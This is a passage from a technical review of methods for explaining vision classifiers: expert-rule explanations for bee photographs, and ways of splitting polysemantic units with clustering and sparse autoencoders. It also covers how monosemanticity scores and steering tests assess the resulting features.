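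One possible reason is that participants didn't notice the actions. When they wrote a short name for the snippets, 77% of the names included the relation to the tracks and only 39% included an action. Another possible reason is that they thought a good explanation should show five very similar images. In their comments, they often criticised the snippets for being too varied or imprecise.

Either reason would matter for explanations based on units. People may rate a multifaceted unit lower because its examples vary, even though it has learned a concept in all its forms. They may give the same rating or a better one to a unit that consistently responds to a slightly wrong thing, because its examples are uniform. People would probably notice a polysemantic unit if its other triggers differed in a way they already considered important.

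The ratings also depended on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When the AI called a scene dangerous and gave a precise explanation, participants who agreed with the decision rated the AI 90.8 on average, compared with 40.7 for those who disagreed. Müller asked how well the AI had done its job and let participants weigh the decision as they liked, so the scores don't measure how well people understood the explanation. The participants were also novices, and a real network's mismatches might be less clear-cut than those in the study.

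### Expert rules for bees

An explanation can avoid naming units altogether by using a vocabulary that experts have chosen in advance. Mirhaji and colleagues developed such a method, called FLUENT, and tested it on photographs of three groups of bees. It uses four concepts and one rule per group:

- A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
- A green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax (the middle part of the body) and pollen on its hind legs, but neither a fuzzy body nor dense hair on its hind legs.
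- A hairy leg bee has a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.

For each photograph, a classifier predicts the group, and four separate detectors predict which concepts are present. All of them use the activations of the same pretrained network. FLUENT then scores each rule by how well it fits these predictions, given how often each predictor is wrong. For the bee rules, the score is

$$\text{support}(r)=\Pr(\hat\ell\mid \ell_r)\prod_{i\in r}\Pr(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i)$$

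The first factor is how often the classifier gives $\hat\ell$, its label for this photograph, when the true group is the rule's group, $\ell_r$. For each concept in the rule, $\Pr(c_i)$ is how often the concept is present or absent as the rule requires, and $\Pr(\hat c_i\mid c_i)$ is how often the detector, in those cases, gives the same answer as it did for this photograph. The method shows the user the rule with the highest support and highlights its concepts, using other photographs to illustrate those that should be absent. Mirhaji and colleagues note that the score can favour short rules, because each extra concept multiplies it by more numbers below one.

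The resulting sentences sound like reasons an entomologist would give, but they aren't the classifier's reasons. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its label, and their results show the difference clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 600 bee photographs for classifiers built on four pretrained networks.

| Pretrained network | Classifier's label | Group named by the chosen rule |
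|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with DINO | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B | 99.7 | 98.2 |

For at least 13.9% of the photographs, ConvNeXt V2-L gave the correct label but the rule was for a different group of bees. The average confidence of its rules was still 0.967. On a second, artificial dataset, the ResNet-50 classifier was right only 39.0% of the time, while the rules named the correct class 85.3% of the time. An explanation that is right when the classifier is wrong can't be the reason for the classifier's answer, though it may be useful as a second opinion.

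The rules also have no term for anything outside the bee. If flowers helped produce a bee's label, as they can for the label "hummingbird", FLUENT would still describe the decision in terms of hair, pollen and colour. Mirhaji and colleagues didn't test for background cues.

Even the accuracy of the rules is uncertain, because nobody independently checked which concepts were visible in each photograph. The benchmark assigns the same concepts to every bee in a group. For example, it labels every green metallic sweat bee as carrying pollen on its hind legs, even if the bee had none or its legs were out of view. If a detector correctly found no pollen in such a photograph, that would count against the rule the benchmark treats as correct.

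All 600 photographs were also in the set that Mirhaji and colleagues used to estimate the classifier's error rates, so the test wasn't independent of the method's settings. They report no completed study with people, and it is therefore unknown whether someone who reads "fuzzy body" next to a highlighted patch learns to recognise the bee or mainly comes to trust the classifier more.

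## Can mixed units be separated into single concepts?

Explanations would be easier to trust if researchers could replace the cat-and-car unit with one unit for cats and one for cars. They have tried grouping the images that activate a unit, grouping the inputs that feed it, and training a second network to re-express the whole layer's activations. Each resulting part should have a single meaning, and together the parts should still account for what the classifier computed. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other.

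### Sorting the images that excite a unit

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, worked with a layer of 2,048 units near the end of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. Their method has four steps:

1. Average each unit's activation map, so that every photograph becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, and take the 100 photographs that activate the chosen unit most.
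2. Measure the distances between these lists and merge similar photographs into larger and larger groups, stopping at a distance set by the user.
3. Run k-means with the resulting number of groups, then discard outliers and any group with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the lists in each remaining group and scale the result to length 1. This is the group's concept vector, a direction in activation space.

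The top photographs for unit 35 showed apples and sports, along with three dominated by a net-like pattern. The nets were too few to keep, so the method returned one vector for apples and one for sports. A feature visualisation of the unit showed nothing recognisable. Visualising the apple vector produced round shapes with a hollow for the stalk, and visualising the sports vector produced large green areas like playing fields. However, only 52 of the 100 photographs remained after step 3, so the two vectors describe about half of the images that activate the unit most.

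Unit 1 responds to underwater scenes. The method separated scuba divers from general scenes such as coral at one distance setting but merged them at a larger one. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't determine whether their own underwater unit had one concept or several. With this method, the answer depends on the distance the user chooses.

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested their concepts on eight people, three of them experts, using the first eight units in the layer to avoid picking favourable cases. In all four questions, every participant correctly picked out the image that belonged to a different concept. They agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time, which is one disagreement in 32 answers (eight people and four labels). The images for each concept clearly look alike, but the researchers don't report the same test for the original units, so the results don't show how much the separation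 helped.

A concept vector also describes the layer more than the unit. It averages everything in the apple photographs, including the bowls and leaves, and would probably be similar if the search had started from another unit that responds to apples.

*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a clustering method that sets the number of concepts for each unit automatically and works on both convolutional networks and transformers. It criticizes methods that fix this number in advance. That objection applies only partly to O'Mahony and colleagues, who fix a distance instead. Automatic settings make it practical to process a large model, but any rule for counting clusters still determines whether divers and coral count as one concept or two.

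### Sorting the inputs that feed a unit

Two photographs can differ in ways that don't matter to a unit. One ResNet unit responds to vegetation on the horizon. If one picture also contains an aeroplane and another a boat, their activations across the layer will differ, although neither object excites this unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE* (2024), therefore cluster the unit's inputs. For each of the 100 images that activate unit $k$ most, they compute how much every unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to it:

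$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

The derivative measures how quickly unit $k$'s activation rises with unit $i$'s. K-means then divides the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters, and the centre of each cluster defines a "virtual" unit. For a new photograph, the method computes its list of contributions and picks the nearest centre.

That last step indicates which of the unit's triggers probably activated it in this picture, information that the explanation of the sports car lacked. A picture of a cat sitting on a car would still be a problem, because the method picks only one centre.

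To test the split, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the images to the parts that mattered to the unit and used CLIP to measure the distances between the crops. A good split places crops from the same virtual unit close together and crops from different virtual units far apart. By this measure, PURE separated the penultimate-layer units of three ResNets better than clustering by activations. It did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal.

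K-means with two clusters split one unit into lipsticks and boars. It split another into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could reasonably count as one concept. The method always returns two clusters, even for a unit that responds only to lines, so a user has to check separately whether a unit needed splitting.

### Cutting a unit into parts

PURE sorts the pictures and leaves the network unchanged. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead build the separated parts into the network, so other tools, such as feature visualisation, can be applied to each part.

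One method starts with channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that matter to two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of the class's training photographs. For each of the two classes, the method averages what the channels below contribute to this channel, then compares the two lists of averages. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, the channel counts as polysemantic. A channel shared by two dog breeds usually wouldn't count, because similar inputs excite it in both cases. Channel 1660 matters to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its similarity is 0.47, so it counts as polysemantic.

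To split the channel, they sort its inputs into those that mainly serve clocks, those that mainly serve cauliflowers, and the rest. If $W$ is the channel's list of incoming weights, then

$$W = (W_{\text{clock}}+W_{\text{rest}}) + (W_{\text{cauli}}+W_{\text{rest}}) - W_{\text{rest}}$$

where each term on the right keeps the weights of one group of inputs and sets the others to zero. The two brackets are the new channels. The last term is a residual channel that removes what the brackets count twice, so the classifier's answers stay the same.

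Hesse and colleagues measured the new channels' activations on photographs they hadn't used for the split, as a percentage of the original channel's activation. Averaged over all the channels their test had found, the results were:

| Photographs of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| The second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

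The separation was clean, although some cauliflower texture remained faintly visible in the visualisation of the clock channel. But the test selected channels whose inputs differed between the two classes, which are the easiest to separate. According to the supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers also picked the thresholds by hand and left out photographs in which the channel contributed little. The method needs class labels too, so it can't separate the fish from the hands in a unit that serves only the class "tench".

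### Splitting without labels

*DUNE* needs no labels and can split a unit into any number of parts. For each patch that strongly activates unit $u$, it lists the contributions $W_{uj}q_j$, where $q_j$ is the activation of input $j$ and $W_{uj}$ its weight. It treats each list as a vector and scales it to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their overall strength. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for dense groups of these vectors.

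Each group becomes a subunit with its own incoming weights. If one subunit's group relies on input $j$ clearly more than the others do, that subunit gets the whole weight $W_{uj}$. If several stand out together, they share it, and if none do, all the subunits share it equally. Whatever the division,

$$\sum_c w^{(c)}_j = W_{uj}$$

where $w^{(c)}_j$ is the weight that subunit $c$ receives from input $j$. The offset is divided in the same way, so the subunits always add up to the original unit's value before any activation function. A classifier built on DINOv2 had an accuracy of 84.3% both before and after the split.

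Any division of the weights is exact in this way, even a random one, so the exactness isn't evidence that the parts are real concepts. When the researchers divided the weights at random as a control, the parts had much less coherent meanings, so the clustering does make the parts more coherent. In one setting, the clustering split 673 of the 768 units in the last layer of DINOv2.

Splitting a unit this way in a classifier's penultimate layer would also split its contribution. For example, the cat-and-car unit's 4.0 points for "sports car" might become 4.4 from a car-front subunit and −0.4 from a cat subunit (these numbers are also invented). The reader would no longer have to guess which trigger the 4.0 referred to.

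Cue-mixing units are harder to separate with any of these methods, because the methods rely on differences among the images that excite a unit. If nearly all of those images show a fish in someone's hands, the inputs for scales and hands are active together and form one cluster. The methods then don't split the unit, and it appears to represent a single concept.

### Rewriting the whole layer

A sparse autoencoder replaces all of a layer's units at once with a much longer list of features. If superposition is what mixes the units, the longer list might give each feature its own place. The encoder turns the layer's activations $a$ into feature values $z$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat a$:

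$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions in activation space, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Many recent versions, known as TopK, drop the second term because it also shrinks the values of the features that stay active. They keep only the $k$ largest feature values instead.

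If we apply this to a classifier's penultimate layer, the class score becomes

$$s_c = \sum_j (w_c\cdot d_j)\,z_j + w_c\cdot(a-\hat a) + \text{constant}$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights to class $c$ and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. Each feature then has a contribution, just as each unit had. The middle term is the part of the score that the features fail to explain.

The loss favors having few active features, but this doesn't ensure that each feature has one meaning. Suppose that hands and scales have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together at strength 1. Two separate features add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of $\sqrt2$, so it adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Training can therefore favor a single "hands with fish" feature if the two rarely appear apart.

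### What counts as one meaning?

There is no agreed measure of whether a feature has a single meaning, and the available scores depend on different things. One group of scores compares the images that activate a feature. The coherence score in *DUNE*, called the C-Score, takes a feature's 100 most activating images and computes

$$C = \frac{\lVert\sum_i v_i e_i\rVert^2-\sum_i v_i^2}{(\sum_i v_i)^2-\sum_i v_i^2}$$

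Here $e_i$ is image $i$'s activation vector, scaled to length 1, and $v_i$ is a weight that grows with the feature's activation. The score equals the weighted average cosine similarity over all pairs of images. With equal weights, it would be about 0.5 for a set of 50 identical cat images and 50 identical car images, if the cosine similarity between a cat image and a car image were 0.

The monosemanticity score used in the study of bird photographs works similarly, but takes the images' positions from a separate encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, show that the score depends heavily on the encoder. The average similarity between two images from their dataset was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP. A feature that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP,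 slightly more than the ideal cat-and-car feature above. When they scored the same autoencoders with all three encoders, CLIP always gave the highest values and DINOv3 the lowest.

Their alternative needs no encoder. It describes each image by the set $B$ of autoencoder features that are active for it, and averages the overlap between pairs of images that activate the feature in question:

$$\frac{|B_1\cap B_2|}{|B_1\cup B_2|}$$

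This score depends on the rest of the autoencoder. A feature for grass might score low because many different animals stand on grass, and a feature for fish held in hands might score high because the same things always surround it. Filus and Pokuciński partly intend this, since they expect a pure "bird wings" feature to appear with beaks and feathers. For DINOv3, where the encoder distorts similarities least, their score usually agreed with the older one, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings.

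Scores that compare images can only detect triggers that look different or come from different scenes, so we shouldn't expect them to detect cue mixing.

SIM@1, another score in *DUNE*, is more useful for explaining decisions. It takes the one phrase that best describes a feature and measures how well the presence of that concept, as judged by a vision-language model, predicts the feature's activation on new images, whether weak or strong. But the score depends on the list of phrases, so a feature with a single meaning that isn't on the list will score badly.

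The study also used three vision-language models in place of human judges to compare the top nine images for each of two features, side by side, and select the more coherent set. This is closest to what people do when they inspect a feature, but it too leaves out weaker activations.

### Features for images and features for words

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Each autoencoder reconstructed image patches and pieces of text with the same set of features. In layer 15, the features scored 0.492 for single meaning when judged by the images that activated them and 0.869 when judged by text. Liao and colleagues conclude that single concepts are harder to learn for vision. For example, one feature for a park bench was also active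 on the grass.

The gap is large, but the two numbers may not be on the same scale. As the results for CLIP and DINOv3 show, this kind of score depends heavily on how much similarity the encoder assigns to unrelated items. If unrelated texts have a higher baseline similarity than unrelated images, text will score higher even if the features are equally pure.

The finding carries over to classifiers only in part. A classifier has no text features for comparison, and a language model's middle layers serve purposes other than preparing class scores. But Liao and colleagues blame autoencoders for treating each patch separately, ignoring that neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. This could equally affect an autoencoder trained on a classifier's patches. It wouldn't apply in the same way to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, where the network has already averaged over positions.

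One proposed remedy groups an image's patches by position and by how strongly the model links them, then adds training penalties that encourage each feature to cover one group. In layer 15, the average overlap between features and groups rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the features still reproduced over 99% of the variation in the activations. However, because the training rewards this overlap, the increase is weaker evidence than a rise in an independent score would be. The monosemanticity score rose by an average of 2.37%.

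### A comparison on one network

*DUNE* compares many methods on the last layer of DINOv2. The table shows some of them, with all figures in percent. "Wins" is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which the AI judges chose the method. "Reproduced" is the share of the variation in the original activations that the method recovers, and "repeatability" is how similar the features are across separate runs on the same data. Semi-NMF is a matrix factorisation like the one Colin and colleagues used, except that the directions may contain negative numbers.

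| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Wins | Accuracy | Reproduced | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 | – |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47.4 | 82.2 | 88.6 | 81.2 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 84.3 | 99.97 | 13.4 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
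| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 78.1 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 57.2 | 77.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 | 91.7 |

Several methods clearly improve on the original units, but which is best depends on the score. Semi-NMF won the most comparisons but came well behind on SIM@1. The researchers also used the centres of clusters of activations as directions, an approach close to the concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues. This gave a higher C-Score than DUNE but a much lower SIM@1. They point out that the C-Score measures similarity in the space where the clusters were formed, so it favours that method.

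Even for DUNE, the average correlation between the best single phrase and the activation (SIM@1) is only 0.34, which corresponds to roughly 12% of the variation. A single concept predicts the parts much better than it predicts the original units, but it still leaves most of the parts' behaviour unexplained. Some of this unexplained behaviour is surely due to imperfections in the models that detect whether the concept is present.

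DINOv2 learned without labels, so these results may not hold for ordinary classifiers. On a vision transformer trained with labels from about 21,000 ImageNet classes, DUNE won 79.1% of the comparisons, the Archetypal autoencoder 62.8% and the original units 39.8%. This is some evidence that separation also works on networks trained to classify. DUNE's developers ran all these comparisons, and better-tuned autoencoders might narrow the gap.

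### Would another run give the same features?

If two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, it's hard to claim that either has found the concepts the classifier uses. The standard and JumpReLU autoencoders in the table had only about 13% similarity between runs. Retraining one of them could therefore change the concepts used in an explanation, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

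How much the features vary between runs depends on the method's design. The Archetypal autoencoder, designed for stability, reached 87% agreement between runs. DUNE, which has no random starting point, reached 92%, though its clustering still varied slightly between runs on identical data. But agreement between runs doesn't show that features are meaningful. PCA gives identical directions every time, yet its C-Score was lower than that of the original units. All the runs also used the same photographs, so they can't show whether a different set of images would give the same features.

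### What the reconstruction leaves out

Replacing DINOv2's activations with the TopK autoencoder's reconstruction lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 82.2%. Even when the average drop is this small, the explanation of a particular decision could be wrong. The 11% of the variation missing from the reconstruction could include whatever decided between two closely scored classes, and the explanation would then list features that don't account for the answer.

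JumpReLU reconstructed the activations nearly perfectly, but its features had less coherent meanings than the original units. Liao and colleagues also reproduced over 99% of the variation, but they used 32 times as many features as activations, with up to 256 active at once, which is a lot to read in an explanation. DUNE has no reconstruction error, but its subunits are rarely zero and often negative, and subunits of different units may represent the same concept.

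An explanation of a decision at the penultimate layer can list the features along with $w_c\cdot(a-\hat a)$, the part of each class score they leave unexplained. If this part is larger than the gap between the top two class scores, the features alone can't explain why one class scored higher than the other.

### When the active patch isn't the cause

People usually infer a feature's meaning from the patches where it is most active. This can mislead in a vision transformer, because a patch's activation may depend on distant parts of the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in a CLIP model that they call "despair". It was most active on a patch of empty floor, but its activation depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and it responded only when a frowning face was also present.

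Their method traces a feature's activation back to the input patches, much as Concept Relevance Propagation does for a unit. They checked the result by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster with the patches identified by tracing than with the patches where the feature was most active.

Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. They found few cases of displaced activity in the early layers and the most in layer 22, where about 14% of features had it. So the usual way of reading features is often adequate even in late layers, but a reader can't tell from the top patches when it isn't. The researchers acknowledge that deciding what counts as displaced was a matter of judgement.

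Even when the location is right, the top images can suggest the wrong thing. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the example of a feature that an AI model described from its top images as a bird on a branch among blossoms. Their own method described it as thin, intertwining branches with berries. In each of two models, they examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most. Descriptions based on heat maps presented a background as an animal for 125 features (42%) in each model. The number fell to 23 and 19 when the describing model saw only the active patches. Because the sample includes only these features, the 42% isn't an estimate for features in general.

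### Clean features without names

A clean feature may still lack a name, as some early InceptionV1 units did, and no separation method can prevent this. But a feature can also go unnamed because of the naming method. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to summarise a feature's images directly, it produced a usable description for 66.4% of the features in layer 5. This rose to 98.8% when the model first described each image and a language model then summarised the descriptions.

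Those figures measure how often the system produced a description, and a fluent description may still be wrong. When a feature has no name, an explanation can show example images instead, which is more honest but leaves the reader to guess what the images have in common.

### Testing features by changing them

Steering is a more direct test, in which researchers change a feature's value and observe what the network does. Ferrando and colleagues gave a vision-language model a plain white image, added one feature's direction to the activations at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. This produced the description of the branches. Random directions produced much worse descriptions, so the feature must have supplied some of the content.

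They then had an image generator make pictures from each description, and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For a middle layer of the vision network in Gemma 3, the rate was 67.5% for steering alone, 79.1% for descriptions based on top images with heat maps, and 83.8% for the two combined. So steering avoids some errors caused by context but does not replace real images.

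*DUNE* tests whether suppressing separated features removes one object from a caption and leaves the rest. The researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision, another vision-language model, questions such as whether an image contained a cake. They found the subunits that pushed the answer towards "yes", suppressed them, and had the model describe the image. They did this for 2,960 image-object pairs, covering 37 kinds of object.

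The score multiplies the share of target objects that disappeared by the share of other objects that stayed. DUNE's best result was 38.9 out of 100, equivalent, for example, to removing about 62% of the targets and keeping about 62% of the rest. This was better than the original units and the four autoencoders tested, but still far from removing targets cleanly. In some captions, a related object replaced the missing one, such as a flatbread for a pizza, a tractor for a train, or a bird for a dog.

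These tests show that separated features can influence what a model writes about a picture, but not that they explain a classifier's label. Filus and Pokuciński came closer to testing that. They trained a simple classifier on autoencoder features, deleted the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. For CLIP, their overlap score predicted the size of the drop better than the encoder-based score did. But this classifier received the features as its input, so its reliance on them doesn't show that an existing classifier used them.

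In the penultimate layer of an existing classifier, the effect of removing a subunit is simple to calculate. It is harder to tell whether the subunit's name is right for the photograph. Researchers could test this by editing the named object out of the photograph and checking whether the subunit's activation falls while those of its siblings stay the same.

### Do the separated parts help people?

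None of these studies shows that separated features help people understand a classifier's decision. O'Mahony and colleagues asked eight participants to judge whether images belonged together and whether labels fitted. Dreyer and colleagues relied on CLIP and DINOv2 and left feedback from people to future work. *DUNE* used AI models as judges. Colin and colleagues found that people matched images more accurately with directions than with single units, but their task did not involve a decision by the network either.

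The improvement so far is therefore mostly in automatic scores, and it may not make explanations more useful to people. At eight parts per unit, the 768 units of DINOv2 become about 6,000 parts, some of which repeat one another. An explanation that lists more parts could be harder to use even if each part is clearer. An experiment like the one with the black border could test this. One group of participants would see the contributions of the original units, another would see those of the separated parts, and both would judge which cue had affected the classifier's answer.
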